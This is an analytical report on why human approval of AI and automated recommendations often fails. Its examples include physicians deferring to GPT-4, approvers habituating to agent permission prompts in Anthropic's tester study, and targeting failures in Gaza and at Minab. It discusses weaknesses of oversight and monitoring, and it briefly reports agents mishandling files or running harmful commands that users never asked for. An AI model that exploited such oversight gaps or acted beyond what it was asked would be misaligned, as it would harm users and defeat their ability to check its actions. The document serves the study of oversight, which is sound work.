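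In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered four questions, and could then change their answers after advice from GPT-4. The average score rose from 47 to 65 percent among those whose patient was a white man, and from 63 to 80 percent among those whose patient was a Black woman. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how often doctors catch it, though the paper is sometimes cited as evidence that doctors use AI advice well.

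The study shows how a physician and an AI model could make the same mistake. On the first question, the right answer was to send the patient to the emergency department, but 62 percent of the physicians initially chose a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers tried the same prompts on ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended that stress test too. Most of the physicians would have had no reason to object to this advice, because it matched their own initial choice.

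Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with GPT-4 either rejected much of its correct advice or failed to get that advice from the model.

### Military decisions

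The published experiments on military decisions mostly tested civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it, and the tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Approvers with only brief AI training may therefore defer too readily. But the participants were civilians with nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how often a trained commander would catch a wrong target.

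Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a command-and-control simulation to compare an aid that only organized the relevant information with others that advised a decision. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, every aid improved decisions when it was accurate, and inaccurate aids made decisions worse than having no aid. The harm was greatest when an inaccurate aid recommended one specific best decision.

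The participants were students, but Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran a similar experiment with commercial pilots. They gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, both groups did worse than pilots without an aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. Again, performance fell more with the aid that recommended an action.

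Targeting software might only label a building as a probable command post, or it might also recommend striking it at noon with a particular aircraft. A commander who gets only the label still has to think through the strike and may notice a fact that doesn't fit.

### From analyzing information to choosing actions

A wider set of experiments has tested whether more automation makes failures worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments that several of them published in 2014. (DOA stands for "degree of automation".) Their central finding is that more automation improves performance when it works and worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

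The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to take over. In six experiments, the least automated version only helped people analyze information, while the most automated version also helped them choose an action. Their average correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. The researchers concluded that the critical boundary is between helping people analyze information and helping them choose an action, because people who no longer choose the action themselves lose track of the situation.

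The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin group. In one of them, the life-support simulation, the students' manual control suffered only if the aid had been carrying out the repairs. Students whose aid only recommended repairs improved with practice, as did those who got only a diagnosis. That puts the boundary one step later, between choosing an action and carrying it out.

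A breakdown is also a different problem from bad advice. When an aid stops working, people know it and have to do the job without it, but an approver has to notice that an aid is wrong while it still seems to be working. In the life-support simulation, the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis hardly varied with the degree of automation: 6 of 14 with a diagnosis alone, 7 of 14 with recommended repairs and 5 of 14 with automatic repairs. But the groups were small, and all three received the same diagnosis. Rovira's experiment with students and Sarter and Schroeder's with pilots are better evidence that a wrong recommendation does more damage than wrong information.

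Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis is weak evidence about complex real work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. In routine work, more automation went with better performance in one of the four, worse performance in another and no difference in the other two. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the findings generalize, but the four experiments are also weak evidence against that claim, because only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown.

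The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, also ran an experiment, though they did not originally plan it as a test of the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they observed licensed nuclear operators following procedures with varying amounts of automation in a full-scale simulator of their control room. With more automation, the operators were more aware of the situation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and they handled failures no worse.

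Wickens and colleagues reply that the test used the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the software guiding the operators kept working and might well have helped them deal with it. The awareness measure also tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, rather than what those readings were at the time. And the operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation, as the lumberjack effect would predict.

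The reply about the valve seems right on the question of approval, because nobody in the simulator had to spot a bad recommendation. Wickens and colleagues concede that it is still unclear how relevant the effect is to complex real work. The pilots' results are some evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but one experiment in one kind of emergency can't settle the question.

### Warnings, training, explanations and deciding first

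The easiest remedy is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). Participants without medical expertise sorted pictures of fictional tissue samples by whether they contained more dark cells or more light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 pictures, all of the same type. The table shows how often participants misclassified those pictures.

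| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors on wrongly advised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% |
| 2 | General warning about AI errors | about 17% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | General warning about AI errors | 32% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

The first two experiments look encouraging, but the third used the same warning as the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" wasn't statistically significant either, so the wording may matter less than the paper suggests. A warning is easy to add and may help somewhat, but the students in the life-support simulation had already shown that it is not enough to rely on.

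The third experiment was more worrying because people repeated the AI's mistake even after the researchers had switched the AI off. Those who had worked with it without a warning got 24 percent of the same type of picture wrong, while those who had never seen its advice got 6 percent wrong. The warning did help here, reducing the error rate to 15 percent. Enough exposure to one system may therefore make an approver's own judgment less independent, which is a problem if that judgment is supposed to catch the system's errors.

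Training seems to work better when people see the aid fail. In earlier life-support experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, participants who had seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis during practice were less inclined to accept its later diagnoses without checking them. General instruction about AI looks less promising, since Sánchez reports a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed erroneous advice. Untrained physicians might have followed it more often, though, so this result doesn't show that such training is useless.

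The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and they lost points for accepting a wrong one. Even so, their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole session.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) shows that seeing outcomes does not always reveal a wrong recommendation. In the study, 105 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictional patients, whom an AI had labeled as highly or barely sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw the outcome of every case, yet they treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56 percent of the others, and at the end they still judged the drug more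 effective in the first group.

They gave the drug more often to the first group, so they also saw more recoveries there, which seemed to confirm the label. They could have exposed the error only by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group. Even a very careful approver who examined patients one at a time would have missed it, because no single case could reveal it.

Showing approvers an explanation has generally not helped either. Festor and colleagues displayed four kinds of explanation beside each recommended dose, and physicians paid the explanations no more attention when the dose was unsafe than when it was safe. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and several studies in which explanations increased overreliance. This makes sense if the explanation comes from the same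 system as the advice, because it then contains no independent information.

The evidence for making people decide first is more promising but incomplete. The intensive-care physicians chose their own dose before seeing the AI's and caught most of the unsafe ones, but no comparison group saw the AI's dose first, so we can't tell how much the order contributed. Choosing first didn't stop them from reconsidering, since they changed their prescriptions in 46 percent of cases. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial also answered first and then changed their answers readily, unlike the veterinary radiologists at Mars. A first answer gives people something to compare the advice with, but this helps only if the answer is reasonably good.

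### What the catch rate depends on

Three of the experiments recorded how people handled the same kind of case without advice, so we can separate how well people avoid an error on their own from how well they still avoid it when a machine recommends it. The last column divides the share who avoided the error when given the wrong advice by the share who avoided it without advice.

| Experiment | Avoided the error without advice | Avoided it despite wrong advice | Ratio |
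|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors, difficult diagnoses | 60% | 43% | 72% |
| Engineering students, life-support fault | 93% | 57% | 62% |
| Online participants, cell pictures (with warning) | 96% | 68% | 71% |

The ratios are surprisingly similar for such different tasks. Some of the similarity is probably luck, since two of the samples were small and the difference among the family doctors may be due to chance. But the table suggests that wrong advice makes people miss roughly a third of the errors they would otherwise catch, and that the rest of the variation comes from how hard the error is to see. This explanation also fits the intensive-care result, because most physicians would presumably never have chosen such extreme doses themselves.

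The best remedy depends on whether approvers would miss the error even unaided or would spot it unaided but accept it when the software recommends it. Suppose half of a hospital's pharmacists would spot a certain kind of wrong dose unaided, and 70 percent of those would still object after the software had recommended it. The catch rate is then 35 percent. A warning that raises the share who still object to 80 percent brings the catch rate to 40 percent. Showing the pharmacists a fresh measurement of the patient's weight might raise the share who would spot the error to 90 percent, which would bring the catch rate to 63 percent. But for errors that people can already see, such as the life-support fault, most of the possible gain comes from getting people to slow down or to form a view before they see the advice.

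A developer reviewing a command to delete duplicate customer records is more like the pharmacist who doesn't have the patient's weight. Unless the screen shows how many records the command will delete, many developers would miss the problem with blank email addresses even if no agent had recommended the command, so telling them to be more careful would do little.

Most people in these experiments also had more reason to doubt the advice than an ordinary approver has. It was wrong in a sixth of the cell pictures, a third of the intensive-care cases and more than half of the nurses' cases. The life-support simulation was closer to everyday work because the students saw only correct diagnoses for two hours before the wrong one appeared. When it did, 43 percent of them followed it.

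## What happens when approval requests are frequent and errors are rare

A developer supervising a coding agent may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. Two well-studied effects suggest that people catch fewer errors in these conditions. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated signal. The *low-prevalence effect* is people's tendency to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. A long run of sound proposals can produce both. Sending fewer prompts may reduce habituation, but it addresses the low-prevalence effect only if errors make up a larger share of the prompts that remain.

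### One experiment on repetition and one on rarity

In a field experiment on habituation, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps over 15 weekdays and saw about five permission warnings a day. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and had quizzed them on the list. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at first but only 55 percent by the end. For students whose warnings kept changing, the figure fell from 87 to 76 percent.

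More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so rarity can't explain the decline. Nothing bad happened to students in either group when they installed a risky app. That may have led some to stop caring, but it doesn't explain why changing the design helped.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. Vance, Eargle and colleagues found in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who had repeatedly seen a routine notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen, especially if the two looked alike. The team's 2025 follow-up of the same name found that the effect weakened when the warning looked different or required a different response. A developer may therefore already be used to clicking "approve" when an agent makes its first request.

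The best evidence on the low-prevalence effect in experts comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the mammograms showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

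The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would make rarity the more likely cause of the extra misses. That is plausible, although a busy clinic has distractions that a laboratory does not.

People may be partly right to become more reluctant to raise an alarm when targets are rare. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance. If the clinic and laboratory rates held for 1,000 mammograms with 10 cancers, radiologists would find about two more cancers at the laboratory rates but raise about 69 more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be worth accepting to find cancers, but probably not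 to catch an agent's mistaken request to rename a file.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people become much more willing to answer "absent" when targets are rare, with no reliable loss in their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. The effect was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

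Boredom may explain much of why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which researchers periodically asked 60 participants whether they had been thinking about the search. Mind wandering explained most of the extra misses in most of the analyses, but the researchers still think rarity has some direct effect.

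Adding more targets does seem to help. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets to the 250 ordinary ones and told the students afterwards whether they had been right. But the students improved mainly at finding targets that resembled the added ones. Planting known errors in an approval queue might likewise help people catch similar errors without helping much with new kinds.

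All of these rarity experiments involved searching an image. A dangerous command is often in plain view, so an approver only has to read it and understand what it would do. Mind wandering could easily affect that too, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a much more direct test in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts.

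They blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated checker, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. This table shows how the decisions overlapped:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5 percent) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to auto mode's. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have only raised the catch rate from 89 to 89.6 percent. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so one or two difficult ones might account for much of the overlap.

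This is a strong argument against relying on a person who clicks through every prompt as a backup for the classifier, but it is weaker evidence about a person who sees only the few requests the classifier flags, because nobody in the study had that job.

The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline fits habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

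The early figure is arguably more worrying than the decline. About five in six dangerous commands got through near the start, before repetition within the session could have had much effect. Keeping testers as alert as they were then would still let most dangerous commands through. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from other software, or they may not have understood the commands. Anthropic reports no comparison group that judged the same commands one at a time, so we can't tell how many of the misses came from inattention.

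The testers also didn't own the code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer would probably read a command to delete the company's live customer database more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the person approving an agent's actions is usually trying to get a task done with it, so a real developer has a reason to keep approving requests too.

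The study does not report how often either side wrongly rejected commands, and a checker that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic's separate test on ordinary commands suggests that auto mode did not get its score that way. The gap between the two sides is also so large that modest flaws in the study's design are unlikely to reverse it. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that people stop reading repeated confirmations, but noted that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

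### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in everyday use, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. If two requests in 1,000 were harmful, an approver who refused only those two would approve 99.8 percent of all requests.

If users refuse 3 percent of harmless requests and, like the testers, 13.6 percent of dangerous ones, approval would lower the chance that an approved request is harmful from 2 in 1,000 to about 1.8 in 1,000. The two refusal rates come from different groups of people, so this result is only illustrative. At the 5 percent catch rate that testers had after 50 prompts, the chance would stay very close to 2 in 1,000, so by this measure approval late in a long session is close to rubber-stamping.

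Quick approval can still be worthwhile because it takes so little time. The first section's approver, who spent a minute on each of 1,000 requests and caught half of the harmful ones, breaks even if a harmful request would lose about 22 hours. Someone who spends five seconds on each and catches 13.6 percent breaks even at about 23 hours, assuming wrongful rejections lose the same amount of time. But if a harmful request would lose 500 hours, the careful approver saves a net 478 hours or so and the quick one about 130, so careless approval is hardest to justify where the potential harm is greatest.

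Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent have rules for programs such as Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The actions these settings allow run without a prompt for anyone to read, and the 97 percent figure doesn't count them.

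Smaller studies suggest why people do this. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before an experiment. Only three read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine whatever the script contains.

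People may stop reading approval requests partly because they learn little from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. It warns against treating these approvals as evidence that the user wants similar requests approved automatically.

### Plans and real sessions

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from asking for approval at selection, because plans also arrive less often and raise questions of taste as well as safety. A developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or does too much at once, while few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. A high rejection rate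 also doesn't mean that users catch the dangerous plans. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment, most people who could edit the flawed currency plan failed to fix it.

The gap does show that the same users don't approve everything. They reject requests when they have an opinion and rejecting gets them something they want.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

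This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode. People who chose auto mode may have worked on safer tasks or given clearer instructions. The model may also have misjudged what the user wanted, since it had to infer that from the record.

The comparison also depends on how often monitoring flags each kind of session, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose monitoring flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then mean about 6 seriously harmful manual sessions and 7 in auto mode, so auto mode's advantage would disappear. If monitoring flags both kinds equally often, the advantage is real unless differences between the users or their tasks explain it.

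### Reviewers over several months

Habits can also form over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests on GitHub during about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

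Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the year, and approvals may have risen because their code improved. Yu and colleagues treat the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection. This is a fairly weak sign, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The study doesn't measure how many faults the later approvals let through, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

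Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues rather than closer reading. The result is more about repeated reviewing than rare errors, because these reviewers still declined to approve most of what they saw.

### Whether fewer prompts are enough

Repetition and rarity may be the problem, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that showing people fewer requests, with a larger share of risky ones, would solve it. In the experiment, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

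| How the person supervised | Average prompts | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Approved what an automated check passed on | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The automated check sent all seven excessive actions to people for approval. These actions made up 70 percent of the prompts in that group, compared with 39 percent when people were asked about every action, but people blocked no more of them. Those who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They may have felt they had already taken precautions.

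Yan's participants blocked far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. The higher share of bad requests may explain some of the difference, but so may the plain-language prompts, the familiar tasks and the different participants. Many of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless. Of the people who approved every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have welcomed the call.

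Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much habituation, so the experiment can't show how filtering would affect someone who faces hundreds. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so that comparison isn't fully random. Still, the results suggest that people don't automatically make better decisions when they see fewer, riskier prompts.

### When doctors override alerts

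Hospitals have dealt with frequent prompts for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys, and the doctor can override the warning. The roles differ from those in an agent's approval gate because the software checks a person's proposal, but the doctor still has to pick out the few warnings that matter among many.

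Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6 percent of them. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides, they judged only 53 percent appropriate, meaning that the doctor had a good reason to go ahead. The average hides a large difference between two kinds of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
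|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | about 6% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | about 69% |

The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate. Doctors dismissed both kinds of alert about equally often, but they were usually right to dismiss the allergy alerts and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. The override rates alone don't show this difference. The best remedy is to stop showing most of the allergy alerts and to get doctors to act on the kidney alerts, which could matter a great deal to a patient on vancomycin.

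Inappropriate overrides are also more dangerous than appropriate ones. In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) studied 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6 percent of them appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but preceded more than half of these injuries. Sicker patients may have had both more inappropriate overrides and more injuries, so the overrides may not have caused the whole difference.

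The number of alerts also seems to matter. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during a visit. They found no sign that responses to a newly introduced alert declined over time. These results fit overload, or a reaction to uninformative alerts, better than a gradual loss of attention to a repeated alert.

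### Twenty seconds for a target

The most serious allegation of rubber-stamping comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

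The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it is lawful. Outsiders can't easily establish how common the 20-second approvals were, because the officers spoke anonymously and a written rule doesn't show what analysts did in practice.

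If the officers' account is accurate, neither rarity nor fatigue is the main explanation. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, so an officer who approved 50 names in a day would have approved about five wrong ones. Errors that common aren't rare in the sense of the mammogram experiment. Confirming that the target was a man would have caught almost none of them, since most of the people misidentified were presumably also men.

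The number of requests did not necessarily force that pace either. Fifty approvals take about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, and just over four hours at five minutes each. The officers said that the army had authorized them to rely on Lavender's lists after checking a sample, and that commanders kept pressing for more targets. Even a fully alert officer could approve nearly everything under those conditions, because the job as described did not include checking whether the machine was right.

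## Whether a late approver can see an error made earlier

Even an alert approver with a short queue and a real duty to check can catch only the errors that are visible at that stage. Suppose the six selection errors in the earlier ten-error example leave no trace in the final request. The late approver can then catch only the other four, and must catch three of them (75 percent) to match an early approver who catches half of the six.

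Later reviewers can see early errors much more often in some fields than in others. In a study of two hospitals, staff caught about half of the prescribing errors before the drug reached the patient. In the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, an error made several years earlier seems to have passed every later check.

### The strike in Minab, step by step

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The US government has not accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States did it. But Adm.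 Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and a US official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, says advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff it would not be released until at least November 3. It was still unreleased on November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Most of what the public knows therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN or the AP, and many articles that look like independent confirmation repeat one of those three outlets.

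| Step | What happened | How firmly it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The site stayed listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility after it became a school | Satellite images establish the change of use; officials reported the outdated entry to several outlets |
| 2019 note | An analyst recorded changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Reported by Bloomberg; an official gave the AP a similar account |
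| Optional vetting | Intelligence agencies could have rechecked the target | Unknown whether anyone asked them to |
| Database warnings | Alerts said the intelligence was old and needed vetting again | Reported by CNN from three sources |
| Last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers normally look at each target once more | Unknown what they did in this case |
| Final approval | Senior commanders approved the strike | Reported by CNN; their names and what they saw are unknown |
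| Damage assessment | Analysts finished two of three phases | Reported by CNN; a US official disputes the reason |

The school building once belonged to the neighboring base. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation from September, which found that the dividing walls and separate entrances were apparently finished by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. But Central Command officers built the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

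The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Los Angeles Times for the 2019 note, but that story appears to be a reprint of Bloomberg's, so the two don't confirm each other. Bloomberg reported that the analyst noticed changes at the site, while the AP's official said that an analyst had identified the building as a school. A note that the building was a school should have removed the target from the list, but a note about new walls might only have prompted another look. Either way, the people who developed the target didn't know. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

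Two other safeguards at selection may not have worked either. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the AP that staff cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists, which were already known to be out of date. It is unclear whether Central Command used the optional vetting, though a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign. Vetting would have helped only if the vetters had looked at information newer than the database entry.

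The warnings are the strongest evidence that someone could have caught the error late. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab), which draws on the same CNN story, reports that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own software for developing targets. Two sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets.

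These warnings showed that the intelligence was old, but they did not identify a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, nothing distinguished Minab from the others, and the commanders would have had to recheck much of the list. Rechecking might have been feasible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If comparing a recent satellite image with a public map took fifteen minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about three days' work for ten analysts. Fifteen minutes is a guess, and some targets would need far longer, but the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a short check might have found it.

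Reviewers usually recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that if they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare satellite images pixel by pixel. But someone who sees only the current image, labeled as a military compound, has little reason to ask for the comparison. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

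The biggest gap in the public record is what the commanders themselves saw about the target. If the file described a Revolutionary Guard facility and the summary repeated that accurately, they could have read all of it without finding an error. If the alerts reached the people who signed, they could still have noticed that nobody had checked the site recently.

After the strike, analysts took a week to finish the first two phases of the damage assessment, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the third phase, a review of all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. One source attributed this to "damage control", because a similar review in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear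 sites. But a US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase and that the two couldn't run at once.

Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from their interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the findings. A late review loses much of its value when the people choosing the next targets don't see its results.

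### Old intelligence or too much speed

The first of two explanations for the error is that people failed at ordinary intelligence work. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, agreed. They said the compound was a fixed target that analysts had probably listed long before the war, and that the analysts missed changes that a closer look at the images or an internet search would have revealed. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in much more information than a human-led process.

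The second explanation is that speed and reliance on Maven removed checks that might have caught the mistake. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the software. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that once took hours took minutes, which left less time for extra confirmation. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, although it isn't clear why. Missing the mistake because Maven didn't flag it would be an omission error in Skitka's sense.

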